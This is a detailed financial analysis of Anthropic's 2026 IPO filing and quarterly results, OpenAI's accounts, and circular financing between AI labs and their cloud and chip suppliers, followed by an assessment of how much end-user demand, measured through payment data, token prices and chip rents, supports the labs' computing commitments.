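Anthropic first published its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares on the Nasdaq exchange. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the September-quarter results, which Anthropic added a week later. All of Anthropic's figures for 2026 are unaudited. For OpenAI's figures, outsiders have to rely on its suppliers' filings, second-hand accounts and the press.

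### What Anthropic earned and spent

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue was then $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of revenue in those two quarters came from businesses that pay for what they use.

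| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (unaudited) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Usage fees from businesses | $13.1bn |
| Subscriptions and other revenue | about $3.2bn |
| **Total revenue** | **$16.3bn** |
| Computing to serve customers | up to $2.4bn |
| Computing for research and other purposes | at least $6.6bn |
| Wages, commissions and everything else | about $8.0bn |
| **Operating loss** | **$0.7bn** |

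Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second. In the third, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. These purchases came to $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

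The net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes and similar instruments that convert into Anthropic's shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the holders. Amazon, one of those holders, recorded the same change as a gain, but Cape Fear Advisors found that the two companies' valuations of the same notes were $15.7 billion apart.

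Cash flow is a better guide than the net loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at a positive $3.9 billion. That is plausible despite the operating loss, because the loss includes $2.2 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash. Unpaid bills and interest earned on savings could explain the rest of the difference. Any rent that Anthropic pays with Broadcom's notes would also make its cash flow look better.

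### The size of the computing bill

Press accounts of the filing differ on how much Anthropic spent on computing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at 55 per cent of first-half revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of computing for research and development, which together would be 74 per cent of revenue.

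Anthropic's quarterly results rule out the higher total of $12.1 billion for the half. The company spent 48 per cent of its revenue on computing in the second quarter, or about $5.5 billion, which would leave about $6.6 billion for the first. But all of its operating expenses in the first quarter, including wages, came to $6.4 billion.

The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development line in the accounts, including researchers' pay. "Compute and infrastructure" is a different category that includes spending from more than one line, since Anthropic uses servers both to answer customers' requests and to train models. The 55 per cent figure is also consistent with Anthropic's claim that it now earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing, if the claim refers to the second quarter.

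If the $2.4 billion covers the cost of serving customers, Anthropic kept about 85 per cent of its revenue after paying that cost, so it does not appear to lose money on each request. Most of its computing bill is for work on future models.

Coverage, or revenue divided by the computing bill, has improved greatly since early 2025. The first-quarter figure for 2026 in the next table is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year.

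| Period | Computing as a share of revenue | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 251% | 40% |
| First half of 2025 | about 200% | about 50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 72% | about 139% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 48% | 208% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 58% | 172% |

The last figure uses a computing bill of $9.86 billion from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

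Consolidation, which counts Anthropic and its suppliers as one company, shows a similar change. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue and its suppliers' revenue from selling it computing totaled about $3.5 billion, and Anthropic's customers paid a third of that. A year later the total was about $25 billion, and customers paid nearly two-thirds. Some of those customers were the cloud firms, so end customers paid a somewhat smaller share.

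### Where the investors' money went

By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent only about $9 billion more since its founding than it had earned from customers. The table below is based on the assumptions that customers had already paid all of the revenue and that the total raised includes Amazon's loans. It leaves out interest and other borrowing.

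| Money in, to June 2026 | | Money out or still held | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $21.3bn | Cash and short-term investments | $131.7bn |
| Amazon | $18.0bn | Computing, first half of 2026 | $9.0bn |
| Google | at least $10.0bn | All other spending since 2023 | $21.7bn |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | up to $15.0bn | | |
| Other investors | about $98bn | | |
| Total | $162.4bn | Total | $162.4bn |

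According to Zinner, Amazon bought $5.0 billion of shares under its April 2026 agreement. Amazon reported buying $10 billion in the June quarter, so the other $5 billion presumably came through a separate purchase. Google had announced funding of up to $40 billion, but by June it had bought about $10.0 billion of shares under its March agreement, and Anthropic had drawn none of the further funding. The table lists Google's investments from older agreements under "other investors".

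Suppliers therefore provided between a fifth and a third of the money Anthropic raised. The rest came mostly from investors that don't sell computing. The investment firm ICONIQ led a $13 billion round in September 2025, and Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the $30 billion round in February 2026, according to AllMind.

This still does not show how much supplier money went toward the first half's $9.0 billion computing bill. Amazon and Google invested about $20 billion in Anthropic during those six months, enough to pay the whole bill. But Anthropic's savings at the end of June were about three times as large as all the known supplier investments, so all of the supplier money could also have been unspent.

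The accounts are more useful for judging whether Anthropic needed the suppliers' money. Without it, Anthropic would still have had almost $90 billion and a business close to breaking even, so it could have paid for the same computing in 2026. The main doubt, which Baker raised, is that other investors might have invested less if Amazon and Google had not invested.

In early 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's revenue covered only half of its computing bill. Amazon's $8.0 billion of loans to Anthropic, made under agreements from 2023 and 2024, were more than three times the computing bill for the first half of 2025. AWS's earlier sales to Anthropic may therefore have depended heavily on Amazon's own money, even if its current sales do not.

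Suppliers have since provided more capital. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that almost all the shares were new, so most of the money goes to the company rather than to earlier shareholders. Parekh reports that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to buy $26 billion of the shares. If they did, they supplied nearly a third of the total, so the sale cannot count entirely as outside capital.

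### One sale in two firms' revenue

Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models directly or through a cloud firm. AWS, for example, sells them through its Bedrock service, according to Fortune (2026). When two companies take part in a sale, the revenue standard, ASC 606, requires each to decide whether it is the principal or an agent. The principal controls the service before the customer receives it and records the full price as revenue. An agent arranges the sale for someone else and records only its fee.

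Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic books certain sales through cloud firms at the full price (gross), while OpenAI books only its own share (net) of some sales through partners such as Microsoft. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends largely on who controls the relationship with the customer and is ultimately responsible. The labs' contracts differ, so both methods could be correct.

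Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model, the cloud firm keeps $20 of it, and the lab spends $40 renting that firm's servers. The table assumes that the two companies agree on which of them is the principal.

| | Lab is the principal | Cloud firm is the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud firm's revenue from the sale | $20 | $100 |
| Cloud firm's revenue from renting servers | $40 | $40 |
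| Total reported revenue | $160 | $220 |
| Paid by the customer | $100 | $100 |

In both cases, the two companies' combined revenue exceeds what the customer paid, even though no investment is involved. Net booking lowers the lab's reported revenue but can raise the combined total, because the cloud firm then records the full price in addition to the lab's net amount.

A lab's gross revenue is the better figure for the consolidation test, because it includes everything the end customer paid. Net revenue is better for calculating coverage, because a lab can't pay for servers with money the cloud firm has kept. The coverage figures above are therefore somewhat too high.

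Gross booking cannot overstate revenue by enough to change the conclusion. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's filing uses gross booking, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that the cloud firms' share is recorded under sales and marketing. Anthropic's expenses in the first half were $2.4 billion for serving customers, $9.7 billion for research and development, and about $4.9 billion for other operating expenses. Even if all of that $4.9 billion had gone to cloud firms as commission, Anthropic would have kept $11.4 billion, or 1.27 times its computing bill.

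### Cloud firms as customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or to build into their products, according to Zinner. An announcement on GIC's website describes Claude as the first leading model available on all three firms' cloud platforms. Before Anthropic filed its accounts, PitchBook analysts identified Amazon and Google as both its largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. They warned they would downgrade part of their assessment if spending by existing customers proved to be growing much more slowly without the two companies.

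The different kinds of purchase need separate treatment because the money comes from different sources. When AWS resells Claude to a bank, AWS only passes on the bank's money. When Microsoft builds Claude into Copilot, Microsoft pays Anthropic first and takes the risk that Copilot's subscribers won't eventually cover the cost. When a cloud firm's engineers use Claude to write code, the firm is the final user and pays Anthropic from its own funds. Anthropic can then spend that money on the same firm's servers, and each company records revenue from the other.

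When a company that finances Anthropic also pays for its own engineers to use Claude, the trade resembles the capacity swaps of 2001. One difference is that the engineers use Claude every day, whereas Qwest left much of its capacity idle. The payments are still not end-customer money, because the company paying Anthropic also finances it.

The totals in Anthropic's accounts give no useful upper limit on its sales through cloud firms. If the cloud firms kept 30 per cent of each sale, the $4.9 billion of other expenses would cover commission on all of Anthropic's revenue. But those expenses also include managers' pay and advertising, and many customers buy directly, so the share of revenue that comes through cloud firms must be well below 100 per cent.

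Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion on the old interest-free notes. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Anthropic would still record revenue from those agreements, but it would receive no new cash for the part Amazon deducted, because Amazon had lent it that money years before.

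### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's first filing left the total of its computing commitments blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Journalists tried to add up the parts. Tully counted $441 billion (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The amended filing then gave a total of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure.

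AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of that total is either conditional or can be cancelled by Anthropic. The other $682 billion or so is firmer. The following table lists the main agreements.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
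| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The first three are take-or-pay commitments, so if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. Either Anthropic or SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, can end their agreements early, so the $120.5 billion is closer to a maximum than a firm commitment. Anthropic also expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but it leaves this out of its table of obligations.

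Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog, which gives a rough idea of the lab's share. It is much less than the $200 billion over five years that Zinner cited from an earlier press report, though the two figures may cover different agreements.

At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than three months of sales at the second quarter's rate. Its minimum payments to the three cloud firms are about 26 times that amount. Many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering lower rates to companies that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

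This comparison makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is because contracted revenue, like a cloud firm's backlog, leaves out usage that customers have not promised in advance. Sean calculates that the three cloud minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic was already spending on computing at an annual rate of $39 billion in the September quarter.

Still, Anthropic's full bill is growing quickly. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualised revenue of $67.8 billion. Its savings and unused credit totalled about $147 billion before the share sale, enough to cover that year's payments twice.

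The following years will be harder. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $115 billion a year after the first year. If computing continued to cost 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times the current rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the September quarter, so the target is not absurd, but growth had slowed from 144 per cent in the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

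If growth falls short, Anthropic will need more money from investors, and the cloud firms will have the strongest reason to provide it. The coverage figures for 2026 therefore do not guarantee that customers will pay for the computing in 2030.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI depended more on its investors than Anthropic did. According to Cape Fear Advisors' analysis of OpenAI's audited accounts, the company's total costs for 2025 were about $34 billion, and it paid around half of that to Microsoft. Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving its users.

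The best revenue figures for 2026 come from the press. Augment, which has a financial interest in Anthropic, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and an operating loss equal to 122 per cent of revenue. Those figures imply that OpenAI spent about $12.7 billion and lost about $7.0 billion. In the same quarter, Anthropic lost $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion.

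An estimate based on the growth of OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft puts them at about $26 billion a year at the time, or $6.5 billion a quarter. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would have covered only 88 per cent of what it owed Microsoft. A small part of the $6.5 billion was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than a charge for computing. But OpenAI also rented servers from other firms, so its revenue probably didn't cover all its computing costs.

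The position had improved by September. OpenAI's revenue reached an annualised rate of nearly $50 billion by the end of the quarter. At that rate, it would have earned about $12.5 billion over the full three months. Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same quarter, or 80 per cent of that amount. Anthropic's payments to all its computing suppliers came to 58 per cent of its revenue.

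The $50 billion is also the right figure for this test, because it leaves out money that OpenAI's partners keep. The figure of about $70 billion that investors had been using would be better for assessing consolidation, if their adjustment for partners' sales was accurate. By that measure, customers were spending about as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's.

OpenAI has also relied more on suppliers for its funding. Amazon and Nvidia accounted for up to $80 billion of its $122 billion round, so at least $42 billion came from others. That $42 billion would have covered six quarters of losses at the rate reported for early 2026, so OpenAI could have paid that year's computing bill without supplier money. But without its suppliers, OpenAI would have raised only about a third as much, and it has promised Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon $688 billion, while Anthropic has promised its three main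 cloud firms at least $276 billion. Suppliers' investments therefore probably matter much more to OpenAI's ability to keep buying.

### How reliable the figures are

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's annual results to December 2025 | Audited |
| Anthropic's results and commitments for 2026 | Company figures, unaudited |
| Anthropic's computing bill divided by purpose | Estimated from press accounts of the filing |
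| Microsoft's $24.1bn of revenue from OpenAI | Audited, from the supplier's side |
| OpenAI's costs and payments to Microsoft in 2025 | Audited, but reported second-hand |
| OpenAI's revenue and loss in early 2026 | Press report |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026 | Press report of a run rate |

Anthropic's amendment provides a check on the press reports. According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg had reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the September quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Anthropic then filed figures of $16.96 billion and 15 per cent. Bloomberg's revenue figure was within 1 per cent of the filed one, but its margin figure was four percentage points too low. Reports of OpenAI's revenue may therefore be more reliable than reports of its losses.

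Secondary accounts of a filing also need checking, and the $9.7 billion figure is one example. Kahn's description of the research costs doesn't match the quarterly data. The 55 per cent figure in Zinner's article does, although the article credits a bot as co-author.

Comparing a lab's filing with its suppliers' is usually difficult. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 relationships. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Nvidia did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, and Anthropic did not name Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. A company may not have to mention a contract that is small for it, even if the contract is important to the other side.

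## Evidence of demand from end users

Anthropic's customers now pay it more than it spends on computing, but its accounts do not show where those customers got their money. Outsiders can look for the answer in business surveys, payment records, counts of AI use and the prices cloud firms charge to rent chips. Payment records are the most useful of these, and they suggest that a small number of heavy spenders, many of them start-ups, provide most of what businesses pay AI labs.

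### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI in any of their functions. In mid-2026, 21.6 per cent said they did, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026). The bureau designs its sample to represent ordinary American employers, so this is the best guide to how far AI has spread. But the figure counts a business that uses a free chatbot the same as one with a contract worth millions, and a manager who doesn't know that staff use AI will answer no.

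Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays invoices for more than 70,000 US businesses, counts how many of them pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share was 55.7 per cent in July and 56.8 per cent in October. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. The blog uses Ramp's data, so it is not an independent source, and its figure covers only Ramp's customers.

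The Census Bureau's survey includes free use, so it should give a higher figure than Ramp's if the two samples represented the same firms, but its figure is less than half of Ramp's. Ramp has many technology companies among its customers, but the mix of industries can't explain the whole gap. Even in hotels and restaurants, the lowest of the seven sectors in Ramp's report, 31.9 per cent of firms pay for AI. Ramp's customers may also be keener on new technology than their competitors, and many firms may fail to report their AI use to the Census Bureau. Both explanations are probably true, though Ramp prefers the second and points to academic surveys that put adoption between 40 and 85 per cent.

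The disagreement over adoption matters less than it seems, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it buys only one cheap subscription, while revenue depends on how much each firm spends.

### How much they spend

Ramp's figures for monthly AI spending per employee differ enormously between groups:

| Businesses that use Ramp | Monthly AI spending per employee | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of spenders | $10,200 | October |
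| Top 10% | $801 | October |
| Median firm | $16.32 | October |
| Median venture-backed firm | $76.29 | July |
| Median firm owned by private equity | $7.38 | July |
| Median firm with other funding | $8.00 | July |
| Median firm with 100 or more employees | $3.39 | July |

The highest AI spending, $10,200 a month per employee, comes to $122,400 a year, as much as many of those employees earn. The typical larger company spends about $41 a year per employee. SemiAnalysis interviewed corporate buyers and found a similar split. Many Fortune 500 firms that are keen on technology still spend well under $2,000 a year per employee, mostly for engineers and data scientists.

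Kharazian calculates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That 1 per cent is only about 400 companies in Ramp's sample if Ramp draws it from the firms that pay for AI, and their figures are volatile. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee in this group fell by 9.7 per cent in August. But Ramp had just raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to nearly $8,000 to include late transactions, a revision almost as large as the fall. October's figure was 42 per cent above the first estimate for August, so the fall was not the start of a slump.

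Ramp's data also leave out customers abroad and most of the largest companies' direct contracts, and they count rented chips as well as payments to labs as AI spending. YipitData, which also tracks payments, finds less concentration, but its figures show that Anthropic has come to depend more on its biggest customers as it has grown. YipitData estimates that the top 1 per cent of Anthropic's customers provided 46 per cent of the lab's revenue in August, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, Wallstreetcn reports.

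### Start-ups that pay with venture capital

Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too*, which uses Ramp's data, reports that about 80 per cent of the top 1 per cent of AI spenders have venture backing, compared with 13 per cent of firms around the median. Venture-backed firms are young companies that have raised money from investment funds in return for shares. Apollo concludes that the start-ups buying the most AI pay for it with investors' money rather than their own earnings. Apollo's funds lead the lending for Anthropic's chips, so the firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

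Combining Apollo's figure with the two estimates of concentration gives a rough size for this group. This assumes that, within the top 1 per cent, venture-backed firms spend as much as other firms.

| Estimate | Top 1%'s share of revenue | Venture-backed firms within the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp: business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 80% | 64% of revenue |
| YipitData: Anthropic in August | 46% | 37% of revenue |

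Between a third and two-thirds of the labs' business revenue may therefore come from venture-backed companies. Excluding that revenue would greatly reduce coverage, the ratio of a lab's revenue to its computing bill. Anthropic's coverage for the September quarter would fall from 172 per cent to 108 per cent using YipitData's estimate, or 62 per cent using Ramp's. Whether end customers spend enough to cover Anthropic's computing bill therefore depends on how an analyst treats start-ups.

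Excluding all revenue from venture-backed companies is too strict, because they may also have many paying customers. For example, a start-up that sells a coding tool to banks can pay Anthropic with revenue from those banks. Venture capital also doesn't come from suppliers unless a chip maker or cloud firm is among the investors.

An AI developer and its customer sometimes share an investor. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. The investment firm Coatue co-led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part. Three months later, Coatue also co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round. Wallstreetcn describes a loop in which Coatue's money goes into Cursor, Cursor buys Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's higher revenue supports the value of Coatue's shares in Anthropic.

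The loop exists but is small. Even if Anysphere had spent the whole $2.3 billion on Anthropic's models, that would equal 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and only part of the money came from Nvidia and Google. The same comparison is uninformative for start-ups as a group. Wang and Chen cite $285.9 billion of private investment in US AI companies in 2025, many times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic that year. The total includes the labs' own fundraising, but the rest could still have paid for everything start-ups bought from the labs.

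According to Anthropic's prospectus, two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, or about $1.1 billion. PitchBook's analysis would suggest that they were cloud firms reselling Anthropic's models, in which case much of the money came from the cloud firms' own customers. If they were start-ups, Anthropic depended heavily on venture capital.

### Customers that also sell to the labs

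Some heavy users earn their money from the labs. Mercor, a start-up that supplies labs with data for training models, relies on the biggest AI companies for its growth (The Information, *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (Bellan, 2026) reports that, according to its chief executive, Mercor spends more on tokens for its own AI agents than on its employees. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and labs charge by the token. When a lab pays Mercor for data and Mercor pays a lab for tokens, both record revenue, and some of the money may have started with the lab's investors.

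Another example comes from Nvidia, where Bellan reports that an executive said computing now costs more than his employees' salaries. Any part of that spending that goes to an AI lab is a payment by Nvidia, a supplier, to a company it has financed.

Nobody has published a total for customers of this kind. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious attempt to trace such connections, used software to extract links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. It found circular relationships, but because public documents leave out private deals, it doesn't show how much of a lab's revenue passes through them.

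### Why usage is not the same as willingness to pay

Usage has grown much faster than spending. Goldman Sachs estimated in September that demand for tokens had increased about eighteenfold since December, Wallstreetcn reports. The estimate relies partly on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, so it probably gives too much weight to price-sensitive customers. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) cites an index of total spending on language models that roughly doubled between late 2025 and June. The two measures cover different customers and periods, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain, and it also reflects a steep fall in token prices.

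Kharazian's October figures show the same pattern over a single month. The average price per million tokens fell by 21 per cent, while businesses' token spending rose by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. If the prices and spending cover the same purchases, token use grew by nearly 30 per cent. A company that reported only token use would therefore appear to be growing quickly, even though its customers were spending hardly any more than in September.

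Counts of users have a similar weakness, because they don't show how many people pay. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI found near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, but many of those people use free versions. Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is Really Weird* puts the share of households that pay for AI at only 3 per cent. Epoch AI's finding contradicts the newsletter's view that this low share is a sign that people aren't really using AI. The share is evidence about what consumers will pay, and free users still cost AI labs money to serve.

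Free credits can also make spending by end users look larger than it is. Suppose a cloud firm gives a start-up $60 of credit, and the start-up uses $100 worth of a lab's models through that firm's platform. The start-up pays $40, but usage figures show $100. If the cloud firm then pays the lab for the part covered by the credit, the lab also records revenue that came from its supplier rather than the start-up. Ramp's data avoid the first distortion because they show only the $40 that the start-up paid, but the lab's accounts need not separate the start-up's money from the cloud firm's.

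A lab can also attract customers by selling its service below cost. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that AI companies used "massive subsidies" to inflate demand, and that business customers lost enthusiasm when the subsidies shrank. But Anthropic's accounts show that its average sale was not subsidised in the first half of 2026, when serving customers cost about 15 per cent of revenue. An index of what its customers pay has since fallen, from over $1.70 per million tokens in mid-September to $0.83 in October. Even at half the price, serving customers would take only about 30 per cent of revenue if the cost did not change. Some customers on fixed subscriptions may still cost more to serve than they pay.

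OpenAI has a smaller gap between price and cost. The equivalent index put its price at $0.45 per million tokens in October. Crack the Market's *Token Economics* estimates a hardware cost of $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens on the newest equipment, based on vendors' benchmarks, and warns that real costs are higher. OpenAI could therefore be selling some tokens at or below cost, but an average price across cheap and expensive models isn't enough to establish that.

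The timing of use also helps show who is behind it. If AI agents worked around the clock without supervision, about 14.3 per cent of use would fall on Sundays. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reports that the Sunday share among Ramp's customers was 9.8 per cent in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as for card payments. Employees therefore appear to start most of the work. This is good evidence against the idea that machines are generating demand for its own sake, but it does not rule out demand funded by venture capital, because engineers at venture-funded start-ups also take Sundays off.

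### Rents for AI chips

Defenders of the AI boom often point out that cloud firms can rent out every chip they have. Crack the Market reports that in mid-2026 current-generation chips cost an average of $5.33 an hour to rent, and as much as $8.50 without a long contract. The figures come from a small newsletter, and list prices don't include the private discounts that large customers negotiate.

High rents show that customers want more chips than are available, but they don't show which customers want them. Suppose a market has 100 chips. At $3 an hour, hospitals and banks would rent 80, and a lab funded by its suppliers would rent 40, so the rent rises until customers want only 100. Without the lab, 20 chips would be idle at $3 and the rent would fall. A hospital that pays the higher rent is a real customer, but the rent it pays depends on demand from the supplier-funded lab.

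The labs seem to be pushing up the price. Anthropic's rent for the Colossus 1 data centre works out at up to $8.56 per chip per hour, about the same as the highest rent that Crack the Market reports. Anthropic's revenue was enough to cover its whole computing bill in the September quarter, so supplier money need not explain the high rent. But if labs are causing the shortage, it will last only as long as they can keep paying.

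### Is the demand mostly external?

The best argument for demand from end users is based on spending by customers other than start-ups. Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. Even the harsher estimate, which removes 64 per cent of that as start-up spending, leaves about $24 billion, more than five times Anthropic's total revenue in 2025. Some of the $24 billion comes from cloud firms, but ordinary companies must have increased their spending a great deal.

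Those companies can also choose among suppliers. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found in June that heavy spenders use several. Cheaper models are easy to buy, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found in July that cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic. In October, businesses still spent 69.5 per cent of their model budgets on the most advanced models. New uses are also appearing outside programming. Customer support departments accounted for 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8 per cent in June.

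Sceptics can accept this evidence and still doubt that demand will support the cloud firms' plans. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the same spending, and the biggest buyers are start-ups in a few related industries that would probably run short of investors' money at the same time. Token spending barely grew in August and September, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Ramp's data. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent in the September quarter, which is consistent with Ramp's data only if most of the increase came in July or from customers outside that data. At October's growth rates, spending on OpenAI would take more than four years to triple, and spending on Anthropic would take about 18 years. One month is a poor basis for a forecast, but Anthropic needs its revenue to roughly triple by the end of the decade to keep its computing bill at the same share of revenue.

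The lack of financial results is a further reason for doubt. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds "zero financial payoff" at companies in other industries. Similarly, a survey of organisations in IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026) finds that individual workers become more productive, but few organisations can measure a financial gain. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, says nobody knows whether customers are buying AI because it is useful now or because they want to be ready for later versions. Both kinds of purchase bring in money from end customers, but a company that is only preparing can cut its budget more easily.

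IDC proposes sales of business software as a cleaner test of demand, because the buyers of accounting or payroll programs are mostly ordinary companies with no stake in the AI industry. IDC says such software has no circularity problem, but that goes too far, since start-ups also buy software with venture capital. Vendors can also inflate these sales by bundling AI features into more expensive subscriptions, which is Zitron's complaint about the cloud firms. Usage charges are better evidence, because customers can stop using an AI feature without giving up the whole program. Ramp found that these charges made up 36 per cent of spending on AI features in established software in July, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. But only 14 per cent of the vendors had charged for an AI feature in the past year.

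The payment data contradict the most extreme claims on both sides. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* is right that the recent slowdown is hard to reconcile with unlimited demand. It also suggests that demand may exist only when computing is effectively free, which does not fit companies that pay $10,200 a month per employee and choose the most expensive models. An economist quoted by Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, sees a growing reluctance to pay. So far, this reluctance has mainly put pressure on prices. Some companies now make cheaper models the default for their staff, yet total AI spending reached a new peak in October.
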